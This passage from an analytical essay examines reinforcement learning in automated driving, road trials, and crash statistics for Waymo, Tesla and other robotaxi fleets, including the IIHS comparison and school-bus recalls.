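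The third is the behavior of other drivers, which is the hardest to test in advance. Nice and colleagues argue that nobody can model well enough how people respond to a team of automated cars, so they consider road trials necessary. For example, drivers may cut in front of a car running a learned policy, as in the bottleneck simulations. The consortium added lane changes based on recorded data to its simulator to check that the controllers could handle them.

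Before the main trial, a pilot on Interstate 24 with four cars under learned control tested only part of this gap. Jang and colleagues replayed the cars' recorded journeys in the simulator and found little difference between the simulated and real journeys, which is good evidence that the simulated car responds like the real one. The comparison provides no evidence about the drivers behind, and the 11% fuel saving reported for the pilot came from simulation.

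### What a safe trial can say about safety

Both projects show that a policy trained in a simulator or with a few minutes of practice can do a narrow task in a real car. The Nashville results suggest some damping of traffic waves close behind the cars running the learned policy, but they include no estimate of extra vehicles per hour. Neither project tested how large a collision penalty should be, because neither reward had one.

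The distances driven are also too short to establish a low crash rate. If the Nashville fleet had driven all its 36,616 kilometres without a crash, the rule of three would exclude only crash rates above one per 12,200 kilometres. Sober teenagers have about one reported collision per 74,000 kilometres. Even a much longer crash-free record would mostly reflect the hired drivers and the factory cruise control. The same caution applies even more to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), in which learned policies set the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 rather than driving cars.

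When a safety driver takes over, researchers also cannot observe whether the car would have crashed, braked in time or had no problem, which a safety study needs to know. The intervention rate therefore depends on how readily the driver takes over as well as on the car's mistakes. Replaying each takeover in a simulator can estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how the simulated drivers react.

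## Crash records of driverless fleets

Driverless robotaxis have now driven far enough for their injury rates to be compared with those of human drivers. No research trial has come close to that distance. The companies that build automated cars say that reinforcement learning helps to train them, but it is one part of a larger system, and outsiders know little about the rewards.

### What the companies say about reinforcement learning

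Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, gives the fullest account of a driverless system. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the car receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A separate model, the Critic, grades the driving and also searches recordings of real driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation before release. These models are too large to run in a car, so smaller ones learn to copy them. On the road, a separate validation layer checks the trajectories that the learned model produces.

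The account contains no reward weights. Even with them, an outsider couldn't calculate the crash risk at which driving and parking score equally, because part of the score seems to come from a learned model.

*Version 2026.26.6.5* (Tessie, 2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for its August 2026 driver-assistance software, which list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. To improve how the car handles small animals, Tesla trained on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". The notes give no formula, but these rewards presumably score the car before any collision, like the risk penalty that Abouelazm and colleagues tested. Tesla also trained on difficult traffic-light scenes from customers' cars, and it reports less tailgating. It now uses one model for customers' cars and its robotaxis.

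NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) a model that writes out its reasoning before it drives. After imitation training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for sound reasoning, for driving consistently with that reasoning and for a good trajectory. When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, the trajectories got worse.

NVIDIA also offers developers a starter reward that adds progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 times the distance from a reference path. If progress means the share of the scene completed, then ignoring the distance term, a full drive earns 1 and a crash halfway earns −9.5. On average, driving then scores better than standing still as long as the crash risk is below 9.5% per scene. NVIDIA calls this a first reward for developers to extend, so it is weak evidence of what any production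 car was trained on.

For production cars such as the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs the learned system with a conventional, safety-certified one. The CLA still needs a human driver. The car that Wayve was testing in London in the winter of 2025–26 also needed a safety operator behind the wheel, according to *AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026). Wayve's founders began with the reinforcement learning described in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, and the company planned robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

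### The insurance institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside analysis of Waymo's crashes in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared 50 million driverless miles (80 million kilometres) from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. It left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

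The main difficulty in comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. A federal order required Waymo to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even crashes that cause injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 25 of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads were reportable and another 39 might be. To be conservative, they counted all 64.

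That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The result depends on which contacts the researchers judged reportable, since counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But matching the human rate would take about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 contacts they left out. That seems unlikely, because across all the companies' crashes, the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of those judged reportable and only 16% of the others.

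| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Austin is the exception, with a rate 3% above that of human drivers, but there were too few crashes there for this difference to be informative. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. A count of two is compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many.

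The human average across the four cities gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most, while Waymo drove mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles instead gives 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

The reduction varies much more by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that estimate rests on 13 crashes and its interval includes no difference. Crashes that injured somebody were 81% less common. The rate for cyclists was 19% higher, but that estimate rests on only three crashes and is as uninformative as the one for Austin.

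Part of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study compares Waymo with the average driver rather than a careful one.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million kilometres). In results announced on September 24, Waymo (2026) reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

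The 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, so human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99% if the human figure is treated as exact.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles to find a significant difference. At Liu and Feng's figure of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over the same distance, and would cause none about 7% of the time.

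The next table gives the injury crashes by type. The expected numbers are Waymo's estimates for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
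| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the expected injury crashes. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was hit from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. A careful car can avoid running into others but has less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

Waymo chose its own benchmark for human drivers, and in San Francisco that choice greatly affects the comparison. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo weights each part of the city by how much its own cars drive there, and dense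 districts have more crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over a region that includes Oakland.

Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since a fair benchmark should cover the same streets. With a benchmark of 1.87, however, its reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. In Phoenix, the same adjustment to the IIHS figure gives 1.96, close to Waymo's 1.95.

In response to the objection about empty cars, Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The age of the cars doesn't explain the gap either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

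### Tesla and other fleets

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a proper comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but had no mileage figures to calculate a crash rate. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, and the company stopped driverless operation that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

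An outlet quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. That is 17.5 per million miles, five times the human rate of 3.5 for Austin in the IIHS study, but the human rate includes only crashes worth reporting to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes met that standard, the share that Teoh and colleagues found across all companies, its rate would be 3.9 per million, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher, because in June 2025 the federal order stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts. Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can determine the true share, since Tesla withholds its crash descriptions as confidential business information.

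Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (July 2026) reported that Tesla had logged over 380,000 miles of unsupervised driving. By the rule of three, even a crash-free record over that distance would rule out only rates above one crash per 127,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles.

### Investigations and recalls

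Some dangerous driving doesn't appear in crash statistics. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Good Morning America reported that the Austin school district had counted at least 19 Waymo cars passing stopped buses between August and early December. Nobody was hurt, so none of these cases would count as a crash. The danger is that a child may step out from in front of the bus, which would probably happen only once in a great many passes.

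Axios reports in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo announced a software recall in December but refused a request from the Texas authorities to stop driving in school districts. According to the recall notice, a car could stop for a bus and then drive off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety researcher Koopman lists a supposed fix in November, then the recall, and then further violations up to at least January 12, 2026.

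A car trained with a reward for progress and a penalty only for collisions would behave the same way, much as the Tartu cars drove past empty stop signs. But a perception error or a badly written rule could also cause this behaviour, and the recall notice doesn't connect the fault to a reward.

In a separate case, the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A later recall in June 2026 involved cars that failed to recognise closed freeways, according to a headline linked in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*.

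### Hesitation, obstruction and assertive driving

EVMagz reports that passengers and other drivers complained for years that Waymo's cars got stuck or hesitated too long when merging and at intersections. According to Education Week (2026), driverless cars from several companies have failed to handle traffic stops during power cuts. Good Morning America reported that a Waymo taxi drove its passenger into what appeared to be a police standoff.

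Waymo responded to such complaints by making its cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change. One pedestrian there described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

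The assertive setting involves a trade-off between safety and traffic flow on real streets, but the outcome is hard to measure. The school-bus violations came to light at about the same time, but nothing published shows that the setting caused them.

Injury crashes don't seem to have become more common. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles and again at 271 million, so the reduction over the extra 100 million miles must also have been about 82%. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by then, so it probably covered nearly all of that distance in 2026, after the Journal's report. This is weak evidence against the idea that more assertive driving sharply increased injuries, because the company also added new areas, updated the software and may have revised the benchmark.

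Neither Waymo nor the IIHS measures delay. Their counts also miss some crashes that sudden braking could cause. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, and it applies the same rule to human drivers. If a robotaxi stops abruptly, the car behind stops in time and a third car hits the second, Waymo doesn't count the crash. Ghimire and colleagues saw such chains of crashes in simulation.

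Robotaxis may also add traffic. If empty and occupied cars crash equally often per mile, about half of Waymo's miles between 2021 and 2024 were empty, so its cars drove nearly two miles for each mile with a passenger. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so the increase over an ordinary taxi service would be smaller.

Waymo argues that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but the threshold depends on which trips the service replaces. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, its cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. A ride that replaces a train journey adds some crash risk, however short the ride is. The extra driving is therefore unlikely to cancel the safety gain for people who would otherwise have driven, but it could easily slow traffic.

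### Why the records can't grade a reward function

A fleet's crash rate depends on the learned policy and on everything around it. Suppose a policy proposes a path that would end in a crash once every 100,000 miles, and a validation layer catches 99% of these paths. The fleet then crashes once every 10 million miles. A policy ten times safer, with a layer that catches only 90%, gives the same crash rate. Crash counts alone could not distinguish the two policies, even if they were trained with very different rewards.

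Other parts of the system also affect the crash count. Waymo trains its cars on human driving as well as rewards, equips them with laser scanners and radar that human drivers lack, and lets them request help from remote workers. It also chooses which software to release, so policies that do badly in its tests never reach the road. A bad record therefore wouldn't prove that the reward was wrong. Cruise's cars, for example, could have failed because of what they could sense or how the company responded to an emergency.

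The driving conditions differ too. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Neither group's mileage is available by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate for each kind of road. None of the cities has much snow, and the published comparisons leave out freeways, where most of the deep Q-learning studies are set.

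Within those limits, the records are strong evidence that automated cars can share city streets with human drivers and be involved in far fewer injury crashes than those drivers. Two analyses with different methods and benchmarks agree on this, although both depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. The largest reductions are at intersections, where a car has to predict what other people will do and where the simulated policies of Kurzer and colleagues and Abouelazm and colleagues crashed most. The finding applies to Waymo's system on the roads it has chosen, and Tesla's figures are too sparse to extend it to that company's cars.

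To measure the reward's effect, a company would have to train two policies that differ only in their reward weights, run both in the same simulator with the same validation layer, and publish how often the layer intervened for each.
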